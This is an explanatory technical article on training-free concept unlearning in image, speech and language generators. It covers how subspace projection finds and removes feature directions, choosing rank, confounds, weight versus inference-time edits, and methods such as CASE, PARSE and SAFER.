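# Training-free unlearning in generative models by subspace projection and inference-time smoothing

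## What is removed, and when a training-free method fits

Training-free unlearning techniques stop a generative model, such as an image generator or a chatbot, from producing a chosen kind of output, with no further training. The target may be a painter's style, a celebrity's face, nudity, or an ability such as imitating a real person's voice. In subspace projection, an engineer finds the few directions in the model's internal numbers that carry the unwanted feature and subtracts whatever lies along them. Researchers developed most of these methods on text-to-image models, where interest has grown quickly since 2023, and later applied them to language, speech and video.

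### How the models produce their output

A diffusion model makes a picture by cleaning up noise. For training, engineers take real images and mix in random noise over many small steps until only noise remains. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, write one such step as

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right),$$

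where $x_t$ is the image after step $t$ and $\beta_t$ sets how much noise the step adds. A neural network, the denoiser, learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. Generation runs the other way: the program starts from pure noise and takes away a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean picture remains.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes how a prompt enters this process in Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the field's work. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, which the denoiser works on. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The encoder typically comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

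The embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes a query vector for every position in the image, and a key vector and a value vector for every token of the prompt. It then combines them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector, and the softmax turns the match scores into weights that add to one. The better a token's key matches the query at an image position, the more that token's value vector contributes there. Two weight matrices produce all the keys and values from the text, so they are a convenient place to block a concept from reaching the image.

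One more ingredient matters for what follows. At every step the sampler makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt embeddings $c$ and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\right], \qquad s > 1,$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$. This is classifier-free guidance. Some suppression methods change this formula and leave the network alone.

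A language model turns the text so far into embeddings, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The layers compute vectors called activations, one per layer for each token or, in an image diffusion model, for each image patch at each denoising step. Embeddings and activations are lists of numbers, so an engineer can treat them as points in a high-dimensional space and look for the directions that correspond to a feature.

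Projection assumes that such directions exist. Xie and colleagues say that concept erasure typically relies on this assumption, which requires concepts to be at least partly disentangled inside the model. They also count things as varied as the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's style, "freedom" and violence as concepts, and there is little reason to expect all of these to be equally compact. If two styles share a direction, a projection that removes it damages both.

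### Three aims under one name

Unlearning research began with privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers asked whether a developer could remove one person's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call this aim removal. They distinguish it from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely whatever the training data contained. They consider suppression arguably unrelated to unlearning and closer to alignment, which means steering a model's behaviour in general, but suppression is still commonly called unlearning. In *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the goal of preventing outputs into stopping a model from reproducing a specific sample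 and stopping it from producing anything that contains a given concept.

Disabling a function is a separate aim, as speech models show. Zero-shot text-to-speech models can imitate a voice from a recording about three seconds long, even if that voice was not in the training data. Someone who wants such a model to stop imitating them may therefore have no training data to delete. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal by the model's behaviour instead. Given a protected speaker's recording, the model should still read the text correctly, but in a different voice.

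Projection is suited to suppressing concepts and disabling functions, but it does not remove the influence of training data, so a company that must honour a legal deletion request needs another method. Methods that act only while a language model runs do not change its weights. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that they therefore leave an auditor no parameter changes to inspect.

### Why retraining can leave the concept in place

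Deleting the offending examples and retraining from scratch can fail completely when the goal is to remove a concept or function, even though much of the literature treats this as the gold standard.

Kim and colleagues left ten speakers, with about 20 minutes of audio each, out of a 50,000-hour speech corpus and trained a new model on the rest. The original model's imitations of the ten speakers scored 0.708 on their similarity measure, and the retrained model's scored 0.687. Recordings of two different people score roughly 0.17. The model had learned to copy voices in general, and leaving out ten people made almost no difference to that ability.

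With images, the concept often remains in data that nobody thought to delete. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own snapshots from places like Disney World, and the model can produce a recognisable Mickey. Deleting more broadly can remove too much. To be certain of keeping Spiderman out, a developer might have to discard images containing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, or the human form.

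Feng and colleagues reject retraining as a standard for generative models on similar grounds. They add that it costs too much, and that separate training runs reach different solutions, so there is no single retrained model to match. But Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, still formally define success as closeness to a model retrained without the data. That definition makes sense for removal. For a voice or a cartoon character, however, a model that still produces the unwanted output would meet it, which is a good reason to judge projection by outputs instead.

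### From feature unlearning to training-free edits

Work on removing a feature, rather than a set of training examples, took shape around 2023. In *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, Moon, Cho and Kim (2024) tried to remove small features, such as a fringe or a beard, from two older families of image generator. These models turn a random vector, the latent, into an image without a text prompt. Deleting every photograph of a bearded man would also lose the rest of each face, and they assumed that the training data was no longer available.

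So they worked from the model's own output. A user marks which generated images show the feature. The average latent of the marked images minus the average latent of the others gives a direction for the feature. The method projects each new latent onto that direction and compares the result with a threshold to predict whether the image will show the feature. If it will, the method shifts the latent back along the direction until it reaches the threshold, and the original generator produces the corrected image. Moon and her colleagues then trained a copy of the generator to produce that corrected image from the unshifted latent, and to match the original generator's output when the feature was absent.

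For one generator trained on celebrity faces, the share of images with a fringe fell from 6.74% to 0.42%. A model retrained without any such photographs still produced 0.49%. In the eight cases where Moon and colleagues had a retrained model for comparison, that model produced the feature in about 0.2% to 1.3% of its images, though some of this may be error by the classifier that counted them. Image quality fell somewhat by the standard measure in every case.

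This method trains the model for up to 500 passes, so it is not training-free. But it uses the same core steps as later training-free methods. It finds a direction from examples, measures how far a vector extends along it, and subtracts that component. The later methods skip the training and apply the subtraction directly to embeddings, activations or weights.

Recent surveys classify those later methods differently. Kim and Qi use three classes: fine-tuning, closed-form editing (a formula computes new weights in one step) and intervention at inference time (while the model runs). Feng and colleagues classify methods only by whether they change parameters. *ActErase* (2026) groups methods into data filtering with retraining, training-based fine-tuning and training-free methods. Sarwar and colleagues divide the training-free class into linear edits of weights and projection of representations,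 and put control during decoding in a separate class, although it needs no training either. They introduce representation projection as an alternative to updating parameters, but then give a formula that applies it to a weight matrix as well. They also classify SteerDiff as a decoding method, even though it projects prompts toward a safe subspace.

A weight edit changes the stored model once, while an inference-time edit has to run every time the model does. Even when the mathematics is identical, this difference matters in practice because it determines who can undo the edit.

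### Projection against the other remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Data needed | Reversal | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A full training run per change | The training set, with every offending item found | Go back to the old model | Holders of the old model; others must teach the concept again |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to hundreds of hours in the speech example below | Prompts, sometimes images or recordings | Restore the saved weights | Holders of the old weights; others must fine-tune again |
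| Output filter | A check on every output | Examples to build a detector | Immediate | Whoever runs the software |
| Projection, weight edit | Often seconds to minutes, once | Example prompts or outputs | Restore the saved weights | Holders of the old weights; others must attack or retrain the model |
| Projection, inference-time edit | Some extra computation on each run | Example prompts or outputs | Immediate | Whoever runs the software |

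The clearest argument for training-free methods is that they save time and computation. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports an edit to the cross-attention layers that takes under 15 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about a minute on a larger model, with roughly 8 GB of graphics memory. In speech, *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) compares its projection method, TruS, which needs no training, with two fine-tuning methods that needed 48 and 430 hours on two graphics cards. TruS uses one recording of the person who opts out and a small pool of other speakers, and it also works for people who were never in the training data. But for people who were in the training data, speaker similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.477.

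Fine-tuning methods vary in the data they need. Some need only text prompts, while others, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), also need safe or unsafe images. Retraining needs the most data, because someone has to search the whole dataset first.

Output filters are common and easy to add. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the usual objection that a filter leaves the model's internal knowledge unchanged and that users can get around it. Bogen and colleagues add that a filter that blocks Spiderman has to contain information about what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole still holds that information. These objections may partly apply to projection too, because knowledge can survive an edit that hides it.

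The last column of the table matters most for anyone who publishes model weights. A person who downloads a model can delete a filter or an inference-time projection from the code that runs it, so only projection that edits the weights offers much protection for open models. On a hosted service, only the operator can remove these controls, and easy reversal is useful because the operator can add a new opt-out or withdraw a bad edit the same day. Sarwar and colleagues note that controls that compute extra activations or run extra denoising passes add some delay. Training-free projection fits best where requests keep arriving, the original data is unavailable and the feature is compact.

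### The order of work

The work runs in six steps: specify, estimate, project, protect, smooth and test.

Specifying a target is harder than naming it. According to Feng and colleagues, early studies counted a concept as removed if it stopped appearing when the prompt named it, even though other prompts could still produce it. Later work targets any output that contains the concept, which requires a reliable way to recognise it. The engineer also needs a forget set, with examples of what to remove, and a retain set, with examples of what to keep.

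Estimating means computing the feature's directions from those examples. Projecting removes the part of a vector that lies along those directions, and protecting adjusts the edit to preserve neighbouring features.

Inference-time smoothing is any operation during generation that grades, gates or averages an edit or a signal to avoid abrupt changes. For example, Sarwar and colleagues describe a defence that applies a median filter over the prompt's token embeddings after a projection.

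Testing covers both the forget set and the retain set, and includes prompts written specifically to bring the feature back.

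## Estimating the subspace that carries the feature

To find the directions that carry a feature, engineers compare the model's internal vectors on examples with the feature to those on examples without it. The details vary, but the basic contrast procedure has six steps.

1. Write pairs of examples that differ only in the feature, such as "a harbour at dusk by Van Gogh" and "a harbour at dusk by a painter".
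2. Run the model on both and record a vector at the same place each time. This can be an embedding from the text encoder or an activation at a chosen layer and denoising step. With image models, engineers usually average the activations over all patches.
3. Centre each pair by subtracting the midpoint of its two vectors, $m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_i^+ + h_i^-)$, from both. What the two examples share, here the harbour and the dusk, largely drops out.
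4. Take the difference $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for each pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$.
5. Apply a singular value decomposition to $D$.
6. Keep the $k$ directions with the largest singular values.

A singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$D = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are unit vectors in the model's vector space, all at right angles to each other. The vector $a_i$ holds the relative contribution of each pair. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the differences extend along $v_i$, and its square is the sum of the squared components of all the rows along $v_i$. The first direction makes that sum as large as possible, and each later direction does the same among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

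Steps 3 and 4 overlap because centring turns the two vectors of a pair into $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, and decomposing these gives the same directions as decomposing the differences. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, offers both routes through principal component analysis (PCA), which is normally an SVD after subtracting the average. It also sets the sign of $v$, because $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. Projection does not need the sign, since removing the component along $v$ also removes the component along $-v$.

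### A small example

Suppose three pairs give the differences (2, 0.1, 0), (1.8, −0.1, 0.1) and (2.2, 0, −0.1). They average to (2, 0, 0), so the estimated direction is $u = (1, 0, 0)$. An SVD of the three rows gives a first direction within half a degree of $u$, with singular values of about 3.48, 0.17 and 0.10.

Subtracting the average from the differences before the SVD would remove the signal and leave only the noise, whose main direction here is about 30 degrees from $u$. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the same point in general. If every pair differs by one constant vector, averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, while PCA returns the direction in which the differences vary most.

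Many image methods skip the pairs and decompose the raw vectors of the forget prompts. The top directions then also include what those prompts share with prompts in general, so these methods rely more on a retain set to isolate the feature.

### Text embeddings or activations

Text embeddings are the vectors that take the least compute to collect, since the engineer only has to run the text encoder. *CURE* (2025) takes its directions from an SVD of token embeddings, as does *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which also weights each direction by its singular value. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues decomposed the cross-attention weights and found concepts in low-dimensional subspaces, which is some independent support for looking for a few directions.

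A single token is too narrow a target. *SuMa* (2025) describes an experiment on a model from which an earlier fine-tuning method had erased a concept. Textual inversion, which optimises a new embedding to make a model draw a given thing, recovered the concept by step 300.

Even several prompts may not be enough to estimate the subspace if they all use the concept's name in short phrases. The prompt alone determines the text embedding, but the activation leaving a cross-attention layer also depends on the partly denoised image, so it varies with the starting noise, the denoising step and the layer. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) compared the two as sources for the subspace on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*.

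For each artist, character or celebrity, they wrote six short prompts, such as "a photo of" and "a portrait of" followed by the name. They computed the text basis from the embeddings of those prompts. For the activation basis, they ran each prompt from 10 random starting noises for 10 denoising steps and averaged each layer's activations over the image, which gave 600 vectors per layer. They applied an SVD to each set and kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variance.

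They then trained a simple classifier inside each basis to distinguish the six prompts from 54 prompts about nine similar concepts, and tested it on longer, more natural prompts for the target. The table gives recall, the share of those new prompts that the classifier recognised.

| Basis | Vectors used | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.120 |
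| Activation | 6 | 0.580 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.643 |
| Activation | 600 | 0.588 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.658 |

Six activation vectors do nearly as well as 600, so the advantage does not come from having more data. The likely reason is that an embedding describes the wording of a prompt, while an activation reflects the image the model is about to generate. Two differently worded requests for Pikachu can have distant embeddings and still lead to similar pictures.

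Recall ignores false positives, so a classifier that accepted every prompt would score 1. Comparing the finished edits therefore gives better evidence. Moon and colleagues used each basis in their weight-editing method, CASE. The target still appeared in 39.2% of images with the text basis, against 13.9% with the activation basis, and related concepts were preserved about equally well (61.3% and 60.6%).

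An earlier version of the work, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), reported a five- to sevenfold advantage in recall. Its conference abstract attributes the failure of text-based edits to paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it. This claim goes somewhat further than the examples on the project page, where a prompt about Pikachu running up a mountain still contains the name. The experiments clearly show that short templates generalise badly to longer and more varied wording, but they are weaker evidence about descriptions that avoid the name.

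Some edits based on prompts do work on varied wording. AdaVD, an inference-time method, removes the direction of the value vectors that the target prompt produces. In the same benchmark, it left characters in 3.7% of images and celebrities in none, while CASE left them in 7.7% and 10.2%. But prompts written to recover the concept succeeded much more often against AdaVD (34.1% for characters and 41.6% for celebrities) than against CASE (11.4% and 4.4%).

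Better text prompts help only partly. When Moon and colleagues replaced the six templates for Pikachu with 50 natural prompts, the text-based edit suppressed Pikachu better but damaged other characters more. The activation-based edit worked well with only a few natural prompts, but it needs activations from more than one denoising step. With activations from a single step, the target appeared in 74.1% of images, close to the unedited model's rate.

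*GRACE* (2026) handles varied wording differently, by placing the concept in many textual contexts, recording the denoiser's features for each, and giving more weight to prompts whose CLIP embeddings are closer to the target's.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made list of candidate directions. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a longer list of numbers, of which only a few may differ from zero at a time:

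$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction in $x$. A single neuron in the original model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers hope the sparsity limit will give each entry of $z$, usually called an SAE feature, one recognisable meaning.

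Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained such autoencoders on cross-attention activations from Stable Diffusion, using 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps. To find the entries that belong to a concept, they scored each entry $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}},$$

where $\mu_i^{+}$ is its average value on examples with the concept and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average on examples without it. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This is again a contrast between examples, but it picks from existing directions instead of computing new ones. Most entries scored near zero and a few scored high, so the concept had a short list of directions.

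The estimate also depends on which image patches the activations come from. A plain average over all patches mixes the object with its surroundings. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) weights each patch by how strongly cross-attention links it to the concept, and reports that unlearning is less effective without the weights.

These methods don't change the generator's weights, so they count as training-free in the sense used here. But they need a trained autoencoder, and training one takes far more data than six prompts.

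A direction that detects a concept well may also be a poor one to edit. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) tested four autoencoder-based methods. The selected features located objects precisely, but an automated judge found visible artifacts in 43% to 61% of images steered with them, compared with 1% or 2% of images from the unedited models. For one method, human raters found artifacts in 90.7% of a sample where the judge had found them in 39.5%.

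When Cassano and colleagues used the features only to find the affected patches, then copied in activations from elsewhere in the same image, the artifact rate fell to between 8% and 22.5%. The steering methods they tested subtract more than the measured amount of the feature, which pushes activations well outside their normal range. The result is therefore a reason for caution about strong steering, but it does not show what would happen if an engineer removed exactly the component along an autoencoder direction.

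### How many directions to keep

The number of directions kept, $k$, is the rank of the subspace. If $k$ is too small, part of the feature remains in the directions left out, and if it is too large, the subspace includes directions needed to represent other concepts.

The usual rule sets a threshold on energy, meaning the sum of the squared singular values. The engineer keeps the smallest $k$ for which

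$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots} \ge \tau.$$

CASE uses $\tau = 0.95$ at every layer. In the small example above, the first direction holds about 99.7% of the energy, so this threshold gives $k = 1$. A threshold of 99.9% would add a second direction, which contains only noise.

The benefit of adding directions to the subspace tends to shrink quickly. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) reports figures for a subspace meant to be preserved, which represents the broader category around an erased concept. One direction captured 89.79% of the information, three captured 98.01% and five captured 98.53%. A score for how well images of the broader category matched their prompts rose from 25.43 with one direction to 26.10 with three and 26.21 with five, and further directions added little.

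Energy measures how far the example vectors extend in a direction, whatever the cause, so a strong direction may be irrelevant to the feature and a weak one may still be enough to bring it back. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) says that no rank is best for every case, at least with its own method, and suggests plotting both erasure and usefulness against rank to look for a plateau. This takes longer than using energy, but it measures erasure and usefulness directly.

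An energy rule also sees only the examples that the engineer thought to collect. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, let the edit's failures set the rank instead. Their method, PARSE, works on the value vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It begins with tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary that steer denoising in much the same way as the target does. It then repeats a loop up to five times:

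1. Project the current erased directions out of the value vectors.
2. Use textual inversion on example images to find a trigger, an embedding that makes the edited model draw the target again.
3. Convert the trigger to a value vector $v$, scale it to length one, and take away the parts that already lie in the erased subspace or in a subspace of concepts to keep.
4. Add the direction of the remainder to the erased subspace if the remainder is longer than a threshold $\eta = 0.6$.

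Written out, the remainder is

$$r = (I - RR^{\top})(I - EE^{\top})\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where the columns of $E$ and $R$ are unit vectors spanning the erased and retained subspaces, and the two subspaces are at right angles. Since $0.6^2 = 0.36$, a trigger adds a direction only if more than 36% of its squared length lies outside both. The rule limits collateral damage, but it also means that PARSE leaves a trigger in place if it lies mostly among the concepts to keep.

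Saha and colleagues switched off this expansion and left the rest of PARSE unchanged. The table shows how often three attacks then recovered the target. CCE optimises an embedding, while UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell search for prompts.

| Target | Attack | Without expansion | With expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | CCE | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Nudity | UnlearnDiff | 27.0% | 5.4% |
| Nudity | Ring-A-Bell | 20.0% | 2.7% |
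| Van Gogh | CCE | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Van Gogh | UnlearnDiff | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Garbage truck | CCE | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Garbage truck | UnlearnDiff | 6.0% | 0.0% |

CCE resembles the search that PARSE runs inside its own loop, so some improvement against CCE is expected. The gains against the prompt-based attacks are more persuasive. The expansion made no difference for ordinary nudity prompts, where the success rate was 2.09% with or without it, so a test using only direct prompts would not have shown the benefit.

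The starting directions matter at least as much as the expansion. CCE still recovered nudity 62.5% of the time with expansion but neither the vocabulary search nor the protection of retained concepts, compared with 22% with the full search alone. Changing the threshold $\eta$ had little effect, as CCE's success rate stayed between 3.4% and 3.6% for values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

The method needs extra computation to do this. Each edit takes 10.7 minutes on a high-end graphics card, after a one-time 4.9 hours to index the vocabulary. The method can also add only the directions that its trigger search finds.

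### When something else enters the subspace

A confound is anything other than the feature that also differs between the two groups of examples. In the small example, suppose a beach appears in the background of every forget example and no contrast example, and adds 1 along the second axis. The differences become (2, 1.1, 0), (1.8, 0.9, 0.1) and (2.2, 1, −0.1). Their average is (2, 1, 0), so the estimated direction is now about (0.89, 0.45, 0).

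Subtracting along this direction fails in two ways. A picture with the feature and no beach, at (2, 0, 0), moves to (0.4, −0.8, 0), so a fifth of the feature remains. A beach picture without the feature, at (0, 1, 0), is changed too, moving to (−0.4, 0.8, 0). The energy rule does not detect either failure, because the first direction still holds more than 99% of the energy.

Held-out examples can reveal the problem only if they show the feature without a beach or a beach without the feature. For example, a beach without the feature has a component of 0 along the clean direction $u$ but 0.45 along the contaminated one. More pictures that show both would not help, because they would all score high.

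Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that ordinary held-out accuracy can reveal little about whether a classifier has found a concept's direction. They trained classifiers to find the directions of 148 concepts, such as "horse", inside an image-recognition network. For each concept, they then trained a second classifier whose positive examples were images without the concept that the first had wrongly accepted. On the same held-out images, the first classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the second 74%, although the second were trained without any images of the concept.

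The paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. Directions for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same rooms, scored 0.44. Much of what the ordinary classifiers had learned was therefore context. These results come from an image classifier, and the effect may be larger or smaller in a generator.

Image generators show signs of the same problem. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tried to steer a model toward the kuvasz, a breed of large white dog, using the difference between the average activation for that breed and the overall average. Only 6.2% of the images passed as a kuvasz, and many showed a dog standing in the same profile. A more elaborate estimator raised this to 30.5% and produced more varied poses. The simple difference seems to have captured the pose as well as the breed, though this example covers only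 one breed.

CASE tests this more directly. When Moon and colleagues used one starting noise per prompt instead of 10, the target appeared in 8.8% of images instead of 13.9%, but the survival of related concepts fell from 60.6% to 53.1%. They attribute this to directions specific to those few starting noises. Averaging over several noises reduces the influence of such directions.

Varied examples cannot separate features that two concepts share in every setting, such as the outlines and colours of two cartoon characters. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) therefore also measures how the vectors of a small set of retained concepts vary, and uses this variation to correct the direction before erasing.

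## Projecting the subspace out of the model

Once an engineer has the feature's directions, one matrix is enough to remove them. Let the columns of $U$ be the $k$ directions, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. For an activation $h$, the product $U^{\top}h$ gives $k$ numbers, which measure how far $h$ extends along each direction. Multiplying these numbers by $U$ turns them back into a vector, $UU^{\top}h$, which is the part of $h$ inside the feature subspace. Subtracting a share $\alpha$ of that part gives the edited activation:

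$$h' = h - \alpha\,UU^{\top}h = (I - \alpha\,UU^{\top})\,h.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit is an orthogonal projection, which replaces $h$ with the closest vector that has no component in the subspace.

If $h = (3, 1, 2)$ and we project out the single direction $u = (1, 0, 0)$, full strength gives $(0, 1, 2)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $(1.5, 1, 2)$. Only the first entry changes. Repeating the full projection has no further effect, but two passes at half strength remove three quarters of the component along $u$.

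The projection is exact, but it removes only what $U$ contains. Saha and colleagues tested it with a basic set of directions, without the vocabulary search or expansion loop that normally improve the set. Van Gogh's style still appeared in 72% of images, down from 76% for the unedited model, and garbage trucks in 92%, down from 96%.

### What the later layers receive

Full projection cuts the length of the example vector from 3.74 to 2.24. In general,

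$$\lVert h' \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - \alpha(2-\alpha)\,\lVert U^{\top}h \rVert^2,$$

so the vectors that contain most of the feature shrink most. Later layers learned their weights from vectors of normal length, and they may respond badly to shorter ones.

In cross-attention, for example, a shorter key usually gets a lower match score. The softmax weights add to one, so the other tokens gain the weight this token loses. If two tokens score 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the weight. If an edit lowers the first score to 0.5, the split becomes 38% and 62%, and the second token now has more influence on that part of the picture.

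Normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard length, also strengthen features that nobody meant to edit. Rescaling $(0, 1, 2)$ to the original length gives about $(0, 1.67, 3.35)$, which makes those features 67% stronger.

It is less clear how much the length itself matters. For *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three ways and prompted the model for a cat each time. Halving all the weights made almost no visible difference. Applying one small rotation to a whole layer clearly changed what the model drew, and rotating each column of the matrix separately spoiled the image. They conclude that direction carries most of a concept's meaning and that the angles between columns matter for image quality.

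The demonstration was small and tested only one concept. Also, halving every weight shrinks all tokens equally, while projection shrinks some much more than others. Still, the demonstration suggests that the change in direction deserves at least as much attention as the lost length. Full projection turns the example vector by about 53 degrees.

Sun and colleagues therefore replace subtraction with a rotation, $W' = QW$, where $Q$ preserves all lengths and angles. A formula based on one SVD gives the rotation that best moves the target away while keeping other concepts in place. After a 4.3-second edit to erase 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised them in 3.4% of images, down from 99.2%. It recognised 100 other celebrities in 94.4% of images, down from 97.5%. With UCE, an earlier formula that adds a correction to the weights, the rates were 58.7% for the erased celebrities and 76.8%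 for the others.

A rotation is reversible, however, so it moves the target's component elsewhere without destroying it. Sun and colleagues also note that the output may fall between the target and its intended substitute.

### Turning the edit into new weights

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. If the input is the edited activation, then

$$W h' = W\left[(I - \alpha\,UU^{\top})\,h\right] = \left[W(I - \alpha\,UU^{\top})\right]h.$$

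An engineer can therefore replace $W$ with $W' = W(I - \alpha\,UU^{\top})$ instead of changing the input. For example, a layer with the single row $W = (2, 1, 1)$ turns $(3, 1, 2)$ into 9 and the projected vector $(0, 1, 2)$ into 3. The new row, $W' = (0, 1, 1)$, also turns the original vector into 3.

Projecting the layer's output instead means multiplying $W$ on the left, giving $(I - \alpha\,UU^{\top})W$, and projecting any bias term too. Saha and colleagues' projection of value vectors has this form because values are the output of a linear layer. Projecting the values lets each layer use its own directions, while editing the prompt embedding uses the same directions for all layers.

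The equivalence fails if the edit depends on the input. A stored matrix applies the same transformation to every token, so it cannot reproduce a gate that edits only some tokens. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), which introduced AdaVD, leaves the start-of-text token unedited because it contains nothing specific to the prompt. AdaVD also uses a different direction at each token position, so it has to run during generation.

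A nonlinear step between the projection and the weights breaks the equivalence too. Suppose a normalisation layer scales every vector to length one. Projecting the example and then scaling it gives $(0, 0.45, 0.89)$, but scaling it and then projecting gives $(0, 0.27, 0.53)$. Changing the weights that follow the normalisation can only produce the second result.

The third exception occurs when a network adds a layer's input to its output, as many do. The unedited vector then continues past the layer even though the layer's weights have changed, whereas editing the activation itself affects everything that uses it later. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt embeddings reach the denoiser only through the key and value matrices, so editing all of these matrices has the same effect as editing the embeddings.

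Even there, editing the weights and editing the embeddings differ in practice when the model uses classifier-free guidance, which also needs a prediction for an empty prompt. Editing the weights changes that prediction, but an engineer who edits embeddings can leave the empty prompt's embedding unchanged.

### Where to make the edit

| Place | Cost | Coverage | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt embeddings | One small calculation per prompt | Whatever enters through the text | Lasts while the added code runs |
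| Cross-attention keys and values | One calculation per layer and prompt | The same text route, with separate directions for each layer | Lasts while the added code runs |
| Intermediate activations | A calculation at each chosen layer and step, for every image patch | Also features that develop in the picture itself | Lasts while the added code runs |
| Weights | A few seconds, once | Every input to the edited matrices | Stays in the model file |

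Projecting a vector with $d$ entries along $k$ directions takes about $2kd$ multiplications. For a 768-entry prompt token and five directions, that is fewer than 8,000, very few compared with the rest of the model's computation. Keys and values depend on the prompt but not on the denoising step, so a program can compute and project them once per image. Activations change at every step, so each step needs a new projection.

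Complete inference-time methods are slower than this arithmetic suggests because they do more than project. Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, timed several methods on the same graphics card. Models with edited weights took about 7.1 seconds per image, compared with 11.3 for AdaVD and 10.6 for SAFREE, which filters prompt embeddings and also dampens features during denoising.

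Editing only a layer's values leaves its attention weights unchanged, whereas editing the prompt embedding also changes the keys and therefore the attention weights.

### SAFER

SAFER, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, starts from images of the target because a style is hard to describe fully in words. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference image and turn its concept into a new "word" by textual inversion.
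2. Put the new word into varied prompts, encode them and apply an SVD. Keep the first direction, $u_1$.
3. Form the projection $P = I - u_1u_1^{\top}$.
4. Compare each further reference image with the first one. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, repeat steps 1 and 2 for the new image and multiply $P$ by the new projection.
5. Multiply $P$ into the weights of the cross-attention layers.

Textual inversion takes many optimisation steps, so SAFER needs more computation than a method that only encodes prompts. SAFER still counts as training-free here because the optimisation changes only the new word's embedding.

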